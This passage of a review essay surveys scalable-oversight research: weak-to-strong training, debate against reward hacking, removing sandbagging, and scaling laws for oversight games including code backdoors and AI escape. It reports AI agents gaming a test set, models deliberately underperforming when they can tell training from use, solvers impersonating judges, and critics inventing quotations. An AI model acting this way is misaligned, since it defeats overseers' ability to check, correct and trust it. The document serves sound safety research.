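Results on other tasks were weaker. On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 0.4 for small gaps but close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student got larger. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This weak result matters most, because companies use such predictions as the reward when they train models on human feedback.

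When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on chatbot preferences and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires true labels. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also traces the method's limits to the weak model and the training objective, and recommends against training the strong model for too long.

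Burns and colleagues point out two ways their setup may be too easy. Their large models had read plenty of human-level text about these tasks, whereas no one has written text that displays superhuman skill. Future models will also know very well how humans judge, which may make a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than a small model's. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning. Their supervisor labelled the examples once, so the student could copy its mistakes but, unlike the models in the previous two experiments, couldn't search for new ones.

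### What automated researchers did with the score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve on these methods. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

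Such gains can come mostly from knowledge already in the strong model. One of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the strong model's internal activity, without using any labels, for a direction that behaves consistently when the two replies swap places. The weak supervisor's main contribution is to help determine which end of that direction means "better", since the method picks the end that agrees with the supervisor more often. The method also gives more weight to examples on which the direction and the supervisor agree. Later, it adjusts the model by rewarding predictions that are confident and don't change with the order of the replies.

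The figure of 0.97 should be discounted because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this turned their test set into a tuning set. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones. Even without cheating, the agents could guide their work with a score based on true labels, which nobody would have for a model that outperforms every expert.

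Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers kept the design of the agents' methods and retuned only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task, and then the results vanished in production*. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse on code.

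The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, which was not the highest score. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, because they tried only a forced choice between A and B. That may be right, but the same result would also be expected if the methods depended on quirks of the small models.

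### A model that holds back

All of this assumes that the strong model will use its full ability once someone shows it the task. A model could instead sandbag, deliberately doing worse than it can while producing work that looks acceptable. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained a capable model to underperform on mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its real ability using only weaker models as supervisors.

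Researchers trained a strong model in two stages. It first learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, then underwent reinforcement learning with the weaker model as judge. This recovered 88% to 99% of the strong model's full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers. Imitation alone recovered 85% to 94% with the better of two supervisors, but only 40% on mathematics with the weaker supervisor.

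The order matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. A model that always answers wrongly is never rewarded for a right answer, but it is rewarded whenever the judge accepts a wrong one. Training the model first to imitate a weak model's honest attempts gets it to produce enough right answers for the judge to reinforce.

The researchers also tried imitation with just ten verified answers and no weak supervisor, and it recovered 83% to 99%. So any training that breaks the habit may produce part of the recovery, and the supervisor's judgment may matter less than the headline figure suggests. The habit may also have been shallow, since the researchers had created it with brief, narrow training.

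The recovery also depended on the model being unable to distinguish training from real use. When it could, it performed well in training and underperformed again afterwards. With the weaker supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, reinforcement learning reversed some of the gains from imitation, because the model learned to perform well in training but could still underperform elsewhere.

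### Training with an opponent

Debate might protect a judge during training because the opponent trains too. When the model finds a new way to fool the judge, its opponent gains by exposing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means getting high rewards by exploiting errors in how rewards are assigned, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge replaces human raters.

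A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, and the model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution before the vote and whose reward was the share of unfavourable votes.

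With the baseline, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed about the same. Training on true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues report the improvement in the peak as a PGR of 45%, measured from the baseline's peak, whereas Burns and colleagues would have measured it from the weak supervisor's own score. Measured from the judge's 66.7%, PGR is 0.56 for the baseline and 0.76 for debate. The two-point difference in accuracy comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and a single run with true answers. The published 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak. A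 company training on work it can't check wouldn't know when to stop, so a method that stays near its best is more useful than one that briefly does well.

The baseline model began to use blatant tricks, inserting text in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions nearly a third of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

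Such tricks spread quickly because they exploit a weakness the judge has on every problem, while mathematical skill has to be learned problem by problem to some extent. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, but the baseline model's ability to convince the judge still generalized fairly well. A few exploitable examples in a training set could therefore have a large effect.

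A critic can fool the judge too. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such a limit, debate training will by default lead debaters to exploit the judge. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. In one version of the instructions, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first but rarely did by the end of training, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

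When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply, although the replies were often a string of capital letters and accusations.

In a separate test, a critic trained on true labels became good at recognising wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A better critic may therefore not help much unless the judge can follow its critiques. In other tests, showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and training the model against a fixed critic gave results similar to the baseline's or worse.

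In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate training also raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to use spurious objections to get correct solutions rejected. The solver can still improve because this kind of training compares solutions to the same problem. Even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, it may still accept them more often than wrong ones, which is enough to push the solver toward correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, so it had little left to learn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* surveys this work and describes the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

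### Rewarding the model for fooling its overseer

When a training method passes a test like these, the model may simply not have found the judge's weakness yet. One way to check is to pay it to look. An experiment based on the word game Codenames did this with two overseers, in the spirit of sandwiching. The model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses the words on the table that are most similar to it, stopping when it hits a forbidden word. The model's true score is the number of good words guessed. A flawed overseer estimates the score but forgets to check some of the forbidden words, and a reference overseer checks them all. The model's reward is

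*R* = *R*ₒ + α(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ),

where *R*ₒ is the flawed overseer's score, *R*ᵣ is the reference overseer's, and α sets how much the model earns for making the two disagree.

Suppose one clue gets 3 from both overseers, while another gets 2.9 from the flawed one and 2 from the reference. With α at 0, the model favors the first clue. With α at 0.375, the second is worth about 3.24, so the model favors it even though the flawed overseer overrates it. In the experiment, this α lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the flawed overseer's estimate by only about 0.05, so the overseer's scores would barely have shown the decline.

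The pressure needed roughly measures how robust a method is. When the model also had to list the words its clue was aimed at, which left the overseer less to check, the drop was smaller, about 0.3, and it took a worse overseer and an α of 0.75 to produce it. Adding a critic who pointed out dangerous forbidden words fully compensated for an overseer who forgot to look for them. Neither change helped when the overseer misjudged how similar two words were, because the overseer still had to make that comparison in every version of the method.

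## Fitting a curve to oversight success

The experiments described so far each compared a few overseers with a few stronger models, so they can show whether a protocol helped a particular judge, but not how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having 14 language models oversee one another in four games and fitting curves to the results. The curves predict how often one model would successfully oversee another, given the general capability of each.

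### Two ratings for each model

In each game, an overseer tries to catch or contain an overseen model, and one of them wins. Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the overseen model the Houdini. Every model plays both roles against every model, including itself, so 14 models produce a table of 196 win rates.

The researchers reduce this table to two Elo ratings per model, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the overseen model's is *H*, the formula that Khan and colleagues used to rank debaters puts the overseer's chance of winning at

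1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. An overseer who is 100 points behind should win 36% of games, one who is 200 points behind 24%, and one who is 400 points behind 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Each further 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten. The number 400 is an arbitrary convention from chess.

A computer then searches for the 28 ratings whose predicted win rates come closest to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 50 points to all of them wouldn't change any prediction. A rating of 1200 in one game therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1200 in another.

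Replacing 196 win rates with 28 ratings also loses some information. The formula assumes an overseer has the same skill against every opponent, so it can't represent an overseer that is unusually good or bad at catching one particular opponent, such as a closely related model trained on similar data.

### A line with two flat ends

Each of these ratings describes one role in one game. To relate them to general capability, Engels and colleagues plot them against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. The Arena ratings are also Elo ratings, calculated from those votes, and the researchers use them as a rough measure of general intelligence.

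They expect the plot to have three parts. Below some level of general capability, *g*₁, a model can't really play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above *g*₁, its rating in the game rises steadily with general capability. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it plays as well as anyone can, and further capability is useless. A model with Arena rating *g* then has the game rating

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α[ReLU(*g* − *g*₁) − ReLU(*g* − *g*₂)],

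where *E*₁ is the height of the lower plateau, α is the slope of the rising part, and ReLU(*x*) equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The first ReLU starts the rise at *g*₁ and the second cancels it from *g*₂ onwards, which is why the researchers call the curve a Double ReLU.

Suppose the lower plateau is at a game rating of 900, the curve rises between Arena ratings of 1150 and 1300, and the slope α is 2. Models with Arena ratings of 1050 and 1150 would both have a game rating of 900. A model at 1200 would have a game rating of 1000, and every model above 1300 would have 1200.

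The tested models may not cover all three parts, so the researchers fit four versions: a straight line, a line with only a lower plateau, a line with only an upper plateau, and the full curve. They choose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters:

AIC = 2(*k* − ln *L*).

Here *k* is the number of parameters (two for the straight line, three with one plateau and four with both) and *L* is the likelihood, which is how probable the data are under the fitted curve. The version with the lowest AIC is preferred, and adding a plateau lowers the AIC only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than about 2.7.

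AIC only ranks these four candidates. The top-ranked one may still fit poorly, and some other shape, such as a curve that gradually levels off, may fit better. Even if a straight line ranks first, there may be plateaus outside the tested range, and anyone who extends the line assumes there are none.

Engels and colleagues first tried the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then landing on 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the researchers ran the programs against each other. The ratings followed the expected pattern, levelling off once models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve, possibly because Arena votes reflect how much people like a model's replies as well as how intelligent it is.

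This check is sensible but easy to pass, since the counting game has a perfect strategy and the ratings had to level off somewhere. Nobody knows whether the oversight games have a perfect strategy, or how capable a model would need to be to find it.

### The four games

In Mafia, the overseen model plays a killer hidden among five villagers, all played by the overseer. Each night the killer eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the killer, and the killer wins if only one villager is left.

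Debate follows the design of Kenton and colleagues. The overseen model argues both sides of a question for three rounds, and the overseer wins by picking the correct answer. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), QuALITY (long stories), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short texts), and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles). They left out one of the 14 models, Gemini Pro, because it was no longer available.

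Backdoor Code uses 225 competition-level programming problems. The overseen model gets a correct program and has to alter it so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input. If it hasn't produced a working backdoor after five attempts, it loses. Otherwise the overseer reviews the program five times and decides by majority vote whether it contains a backdoor. The overseen model wins if the overseer misses the backdoor.

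Wargames simulates five months at a fictional AI company. The overseen model plays an AI trying to escape, and the overseer plays a system that monitors it. Each month both submit five actions to a narrator, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, who describes what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. The researchers ran 50 games for each pair of models. They excluded Claude 3.5 Haiku because it often refused to play.

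| Game | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Overseen model's rating as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply, but from a lower level |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly stays flat |

These results differ too much to support one general law of oversight. Engels and colleagues find Backdoor Code the most worrying, because the overseen models improve much more with general capability than the overseers do. But the overseers started well ahead, and even the strongest overseen models didn't clearly win more than half of games against the weakest overseers.

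In Debate, the flat line means that judges were about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones. This makes sense when the same model argues both sides, since any gain in persuasiveness also helps the truthful side. The result is still less hopeful than that of Khan and colleagues, whose model judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. The pattern was similar for QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ the judges' ratings hardly rose either.

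The flat line in Wargames is less certain. The paper calls the overseen models' ratings mostly constant, but the researchers' blog summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes them as rising, though more slowly and less regularly than the overseers' ratings.

### When the same gap gives different results

The fitted lines don't make oversight depend only on the capability gap. Suppose the overseer has general capability *g* and the overseen model has *g* + *d*, so that *d* is the gap. Let *a* be the slope of the overseers' line and *b* the slope of the overseen models' line. As long as both models are on the rising parts, the overseer's lead in the game is

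*c* + (*a* − *b*)*g* − *bd*,

where *c* is a constant for that game. The size of the gap matters only through *b*, which is how much the overseen models gain from being more capable. The two models' overall level matters too, unless the slopes are equal.

In the next table, two models with an Arena rating of 1200 are evenly matched in the game, and the gap is always 100 points. The slopes are hypothetical.

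| Slopes | Overseer at 1200, overseen model at 1300 | Overseer at 1300, overseen model at 1400 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers 1, overseen models 0.5 | 43% | 50% |
| Both 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Overseers 0.5, overseen models 1 | 36% | 30% |

In the first row, oversight gets easier as AI advances, much like in Mafia, even though the overseer stays 100 points behind. In the last row, oversight gets harder, as in Backdoor Code.

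In Debate, and roughly in Wargames, *b* is close to zero, so the gap almost disappears from the formula and the overseer's success depends on its own capability, however strong its opponent is. In Backdoor Code, *a* is small, so success depends mostly on the overseen model's capability. None of the four games therefore gives a simple curve of oversight success against the capability gap, and predicting success at a given gap also requires knowing how capable the overseer is.

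### A range of 274 points

The weakest of the 14 models, Llama 3.2 3B, had an Arena rating of 1103, and the strongest, the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, had 1377, so the largest gap in the experiment was 274 points. By the Elo formula, people comparing replies from these two models would prefer the weaker model's about 17% of the time. This gap is large for chatbots, but much smaller than the gap between a person and a system that no expert can check.

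Engels and colleagues estimate success rates for a gap of 400 points, but most of their data come from much smaller gaps. The overseer is weaker than the model it oversees in only 91 of the 196 possible pairings. Of those 91, the gap is at most 100 points in 53 and more than 200 in just 8. The 400-point estimates therefore depend on the lines staying straight well beyond any gap they tested.

The models also aren't an even sample of AI systems. Google and Meta made 11 of the 14. Three of the four strongest are versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and three of the four weakest are Meta's Llama models. Some of what looks like the effect of general capability could be a difference between the two companies' training methods. The win rates are also noisy because Debate used just 20 questions per dataset and Wargames just 50 games per pair, which makes any prediction more uncertain.

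A fit to small models can also underestimate how fast the effort needed for safety grows. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) treats this effort as a sum over several kinds of failure, with the effort for each kind growing as some power of the model's size. At small sizes a slow-growing kind may account for nearly all the effort, but the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. For example, if the total for a model of size *n* is 100*n*^0.5 + *n*^1.5, it grows roughly like *n*^0.5 when *n* is 1 and almost like *n*^1.5 when *n* is 10,000. Canale proves that a fit to small models underestimates growth at larger sizes whenever the total is a sum of this kind.

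His own measurements offer slight evidence of this. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct risky attitudes they expressed grew as model size to the power 0.48, but the exponent approached 1 among the largest models. Computation isn't the same measure as an Elo rating, and nobody has shown that oversight failures add up in this way. Still, an overseer facing both clumsy and subtle deception could be in a similar position if the subtle kind is rare among weak models and grows quickly.

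### What it takes to win

Stronger models won more often in Backdoor Code mostly because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer, so the steep line is not good evidence that more capable models are better at hiding things.

A hypothetical example shows how the rating can mislead. Suppose overseers miss 40% of working backdoors, no matter which model wrote them. A weak model that produces a working backdoor for 30% of the problems wins 12% of its games, and a strong model that does so for 80% wins 32%. The Elo formula puts them about 215 points apart, although both are equally easy to catch. The line also couldn't keep rising, because a model whose backdoors always worked would still win only 40% of its games. To win more, models would have to get better at concealment, and these 14 showed no sign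 of that.

Overseers in this game also review only code that contains a working backdoor, so an overseer that flagged everything would win every game. Their instructions tell them to let legitimate code through, but the game counts only false approvals, not false rejections. An overseer's rating may therefore partly measure how readily it flags code.

Comparing success rates between games also requires knowing how often an overseer would succeed by guessing. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of the debates, but that random players almost never win the other three games. That seems too pessimistic for Mafia. If the game starts with a night, there are four villagers and the killer at the first vote, and two villagers and the killer at the second. Villagers who eliminated a random player each time would win 7 games in 15, or 47%.

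The fitted lines don't allow for this. If the overseen models' ratings keep rising while the overseer's stays the same, the overseer's predicted chance of winning falls towards zero. Long before it gets close to zero, villagers would do better by ignoring the discussion and voting at random. A prediction below the guessing rate therefore describes overseers who keep listening to a player who is fooling them, not the best that overseers could do.

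In all four games, the researchers also prompted models to mislead or escape rather than training them to, because they couldn't retrain the many proprietary ones. A model that had been rewarded for fooling overseers, like those in the previous section, could be far better at it than one would expect from its Arena rating. A model's results also depend on its willingness to play as well as its ability, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals in Wargames show.

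Models can differ greatly in how they respond to pressure to deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often AI agents deceived with and without an inducement to do so. Among models of similar coding ability, Claude models deceived more often than GPT models when induced, and the inducement raised their deception rates by more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had similar rates despite different capability scores. A company's training choices may therefore affect how a model behaves in the overseen role as much as its general capability does.

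Engels and colleagues also didn't test any human overseers. People could play these games and get a rating in each, but they have no Arena rating, so they couldn't be placed on the horizontal axis. Even if they could, they may not fit the models' curve. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* judged capability from general benchmarks and considered the gap to the debaters largest for people and for small open models. Yet debate made people more accurate, while the model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

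### One scale or several

Plotting every rating against Arena scores assumes that one number can describe a model's general capability, which is a fair approximation for ordinary benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying variable accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% across five benchmarks, although scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04).

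Those benchmarks mainly test problem solving, so they provide little evidence about whether the same scale predicts how well one model oversees another. Ratings from games seem to depend more on what the games require. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 games and recalculated their ratings for each type of game. The overall ranking was close to the ranking on games with hidden roles, such as Mafia. But in games where players choose from a fixed table of payoffs, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last.

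Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, come closer to oversight. They use a second model to calculate how improbable the words in the first model's answer are. If the first model's answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model assigns that year a low probability, the answer is probably wrong. They score the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher improbability score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5.

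If general capability were what mattered, checking should improve as the checker's lead over the first model grows. The researchers found this on only one of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correlation between the checker's lead and its success |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.63 (p = 0.03) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.12 (p = 0.71) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 (p = 0.43) |

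On MMLU, the best checkers were often models of the same size from a different family. Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.90 when it checked OLMo-7B, which was 15 points less accurate, and 0.84 when it checked the much smaller Qwen-0.5B, which was 30 points less accurate. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different mistakes, so each can notice errors that the other makes with confidence. On TriviaQA, where the checker had to know facts that the other model didn't, a larger lead in accuracy helped.

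These results are hard to fit into a system that gives each model a single overseer rating, because a checker's success may depend on whether it shares the other model's blind spots. The evidence is limited, since the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the checker was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. The important case is an overseer that is weaker than the model it oversees. The method also reads a model's probabilities instead of asking for its judgment.

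*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) also points in this direction. It tested nine language models as safety monitors and found no sign that the more capable ones came closer to the best possible performance (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). With nine models, though, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

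Wang cites Engels and colleagues for the view that the capability gap drives oversight failure, but in the training experiments described earlier, the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor. Still, neither general capability nor that initial skill fully explained the results. Two judges from different families started with nearly the same skill (AUROCs of 0.70). When Wang trained the same model against each, 30% of the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected were getting through after about 18 steps with one judge and 34 with the other.

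A single capability scale probably works for broad comparisons, such as between a 3-billion-parameter model and a frontier model. Within a range as narrow as 274 points, though, differences between model families and kinds of task could easily be as large as the effect of general capability.

### Newer models

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated them with newer models or refitted the curves. Canale's October 2026 review of how safety problems change with scale still cites their paper as the work that relates oversight success to the capability gap. A repeat would be especially useful for Backdoor Code, since today's models write working code far more reliably. If newer models' ratings have levelled off, the old slope mostly reflected programming skill, but if ratings are still rising, models have probably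 become better at concealment.

The closest study to a rerun is *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), in which ten models played 14,000 four-player games of a simplified version of Mafia. On the first night, the killer always eliminates one villager and the detective always learns who the killer is. The remaining villager then hears the killer and the detective accuse each other and must decide whom to believe.

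Larger models had no consistent advantage. The lightweight Grok 3 Mini chose best, with 85.7% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. Engels and colleagues had found that villagers' ratings rose with general capability. The two studies used different models and rules, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the newer study gives little reason to expect the rise to continue.

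Costa and Vicente also use a different formula for the probability *p* that the killer wins:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*).

In this formula, *m* is the killer's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. A villager with *v* = 0 wins half the time against any killer, whereas in the Elo formula a weak overseer almost always loses to a strong enough opponent.

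A more responsive villager isn't always better off. If the detective is more convincing than the killer by one unit (*m* − *d* = −1), raising *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the killer's chance of winning from 27% to 12%. If the killer is more convincing by one unit, the same change raises that chance from 73% to 88%. A more responsive overseer therefore helps only if someone tells the truth persuasively enough, which debate also relies on.

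The formula predicted win rates well for combinations of models that Costa and Vicente had left out of the fit. Its average squared error was 0.007, compared with 0.031 for always predicting 50%. They tested 140 of the 1,000 possible combinations, and in each of these the same model played at least two of the three roles. The largest errors came where the formula predicted a high chance of the killer winning, so it is least reliable where oversight usually fails.

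## Chains of overseers

In most of the games, the fitted lines predict that a weak overseer will usually lose to a much stronger model. One way to avoid such mismatches is to oversee in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight (NSO). According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), its appeal is that people would not have to supervise superhuman systems by themselves. But a chain with more steps has more places to fail, so Engels and colleagues used their curves to calculate the best number of steps and how often the best chain would succeed.

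### Splitting the gap

Let *G* be the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the strongest model in the chain, the target. Let *D* be the target's lead over the first overseer in the game. The chain divides *G* into *n* equal steps. For simplicity, suppose that each point of general capability adds one point of game rating in either role.

The target leads the first overseer by *D*. An overseen model that was only as capable as the first overseer would have a game rating *G* points lower than the target's, so its lead would be *D* − *G*. This is the overseen side's advantage between equals, and it is negative if the game favours the overseer. At each step of the chain the overseen model is *G*/*n* points more capable than its overseer, so its lead is *D* − *G* + *G*/*n*. By the Elo formula, the odds against the overseer are then

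*q* = 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400),

and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + *q*). The chain works only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances:

*p*(*n*) = (1 + *q*)^(−*n*).

Take *G* = 500 and *D* = 300. Between equals, the overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time.

| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Overseen model's lead in the game | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
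|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | 50 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Two steps are best, but even that chain fails 82% of the time.

### When another step helps

Shorter steps make oversight easier, but each overseer still faces a model at least as capable as itself, so in this example its success rate can never exceed 76%. A long chain multiplies many of these rates together, so extra steps help only when overseers have a high success rate against equally capable models.

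If equals are evenly matched (*D* = *G*), a single step is always best. The odds against the overseer in a single step are then *q*ⁿ. Expanding (1 + *q*)ⁿ gives 1 + *q*ⁿ plus other positive terms, so the chain's chance of success is lower than 1/(1 + *q*ⁿ), the chance with one step. If the game favours the overseen model, *q*ⁿ is larger than the single-step odds, and the same argument holds. Engels and colleagues proved the result for evenly matched equals and for games that are extremely hard for the overseer, and their simulations suggested that it also holds in between.

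At the other extreme, where the overseer almost always wins, the chain's chance of failure is roughly *nq*, so the best number of steps approaches *G* ln(10)/400, or one step for about every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points this gives 8.6, and the numerical search found nine to be best. The best steps are longer in games less favourable to the overseer. Under these assumptions, a chain of many tiny steps isn't the best design even when the overseers are very strong.

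A chain can still help a great deal. In some simulated games, using the best number of steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

When the slopes are unequal, some steps are harder than others. If overseers gain more from general capability than overseen models do, the later steps are easier, and the best number of steps increases with the gap. Engels and colleagues found this for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the overseers start ahead but the overseen models catch up, so two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps.

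### Success at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues estimate the chance of success at 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate when the target is 400 points above the first overseer and each game uses its best number of steps.

The Debate figure is close to what a judge would get by tossing a coin, although it is much higher than the others. The Mafia figure is well below the 47% calculated earlier for villagers who vote at random, because the fitted lines don't account for guessing. Engels and colleagues report that success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off near 50%.

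These rates also apply only when every overseen model is trying to win. The experimenters told the models to deceive or escape, so a 10% success rate doesn't mean that 90% of real chains would end in disaster. A developer whose models rarely tried to deceive anyone would see fewer failures. The rates aren't forecasts for real systems, because they come from four games played by models from early 2025, and the researchers extrapolated beyond the 274-point range they had tested.

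The formula can also be used in reverse to find how much a game must favour the overseer. With equal unit slopes, a chain that crosses 400 points with 99% success needs overseers who lose only about one game in 630 to equally capable opponents. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for oversight methods that give the overseer a large head start and let it benefit more from its intelligence than its opponent does.

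### A flaw that all the models share

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). For the whole chain to reach 99%, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could raise or lower the chain's chance of success. Suppose each step fails 1% of the time, but only because of a single blind spot that either all the models have or none has. The steps then all fail together, so the chain succeeds 99% of the time. Whatever the dependence, ten steps at 99% must give between 90% and 99%, because ten risks of 1% can't add up to more than 10%. Independence is close to the worst case here.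 For the two-step chain in the table, with 43% at each step, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0% to 43% by the same reasoning.

These calculations assume that the 99% success rate for each step is correct. A shared flaw does more damage if it did not show up in the tests that produced that figure. If there is a 5% chance that all the models have such a flaw and that it defeats the oversight, the ten-step chain succeeds about 86% of the time, and improving the individual steps cannot raise that above 95%.

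Shared flaws also undermine using more than one overseer to make a step reliable. Two overseers who each miss 10% of bad models would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this kind of assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If the two overseers' mistakes overlapped that much, they would together miss about 9.5% of bad models, and a ten-step chain with two such overseers at each step would succeed 37% of the time, compared with 90% if their mistakes were independent.

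Replacing one agent with a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company made no further detectable difference. The tasks tested whether the agents followed set rules, not whether one could catch the other deceiving it, so the 90% may not apply to oversight.

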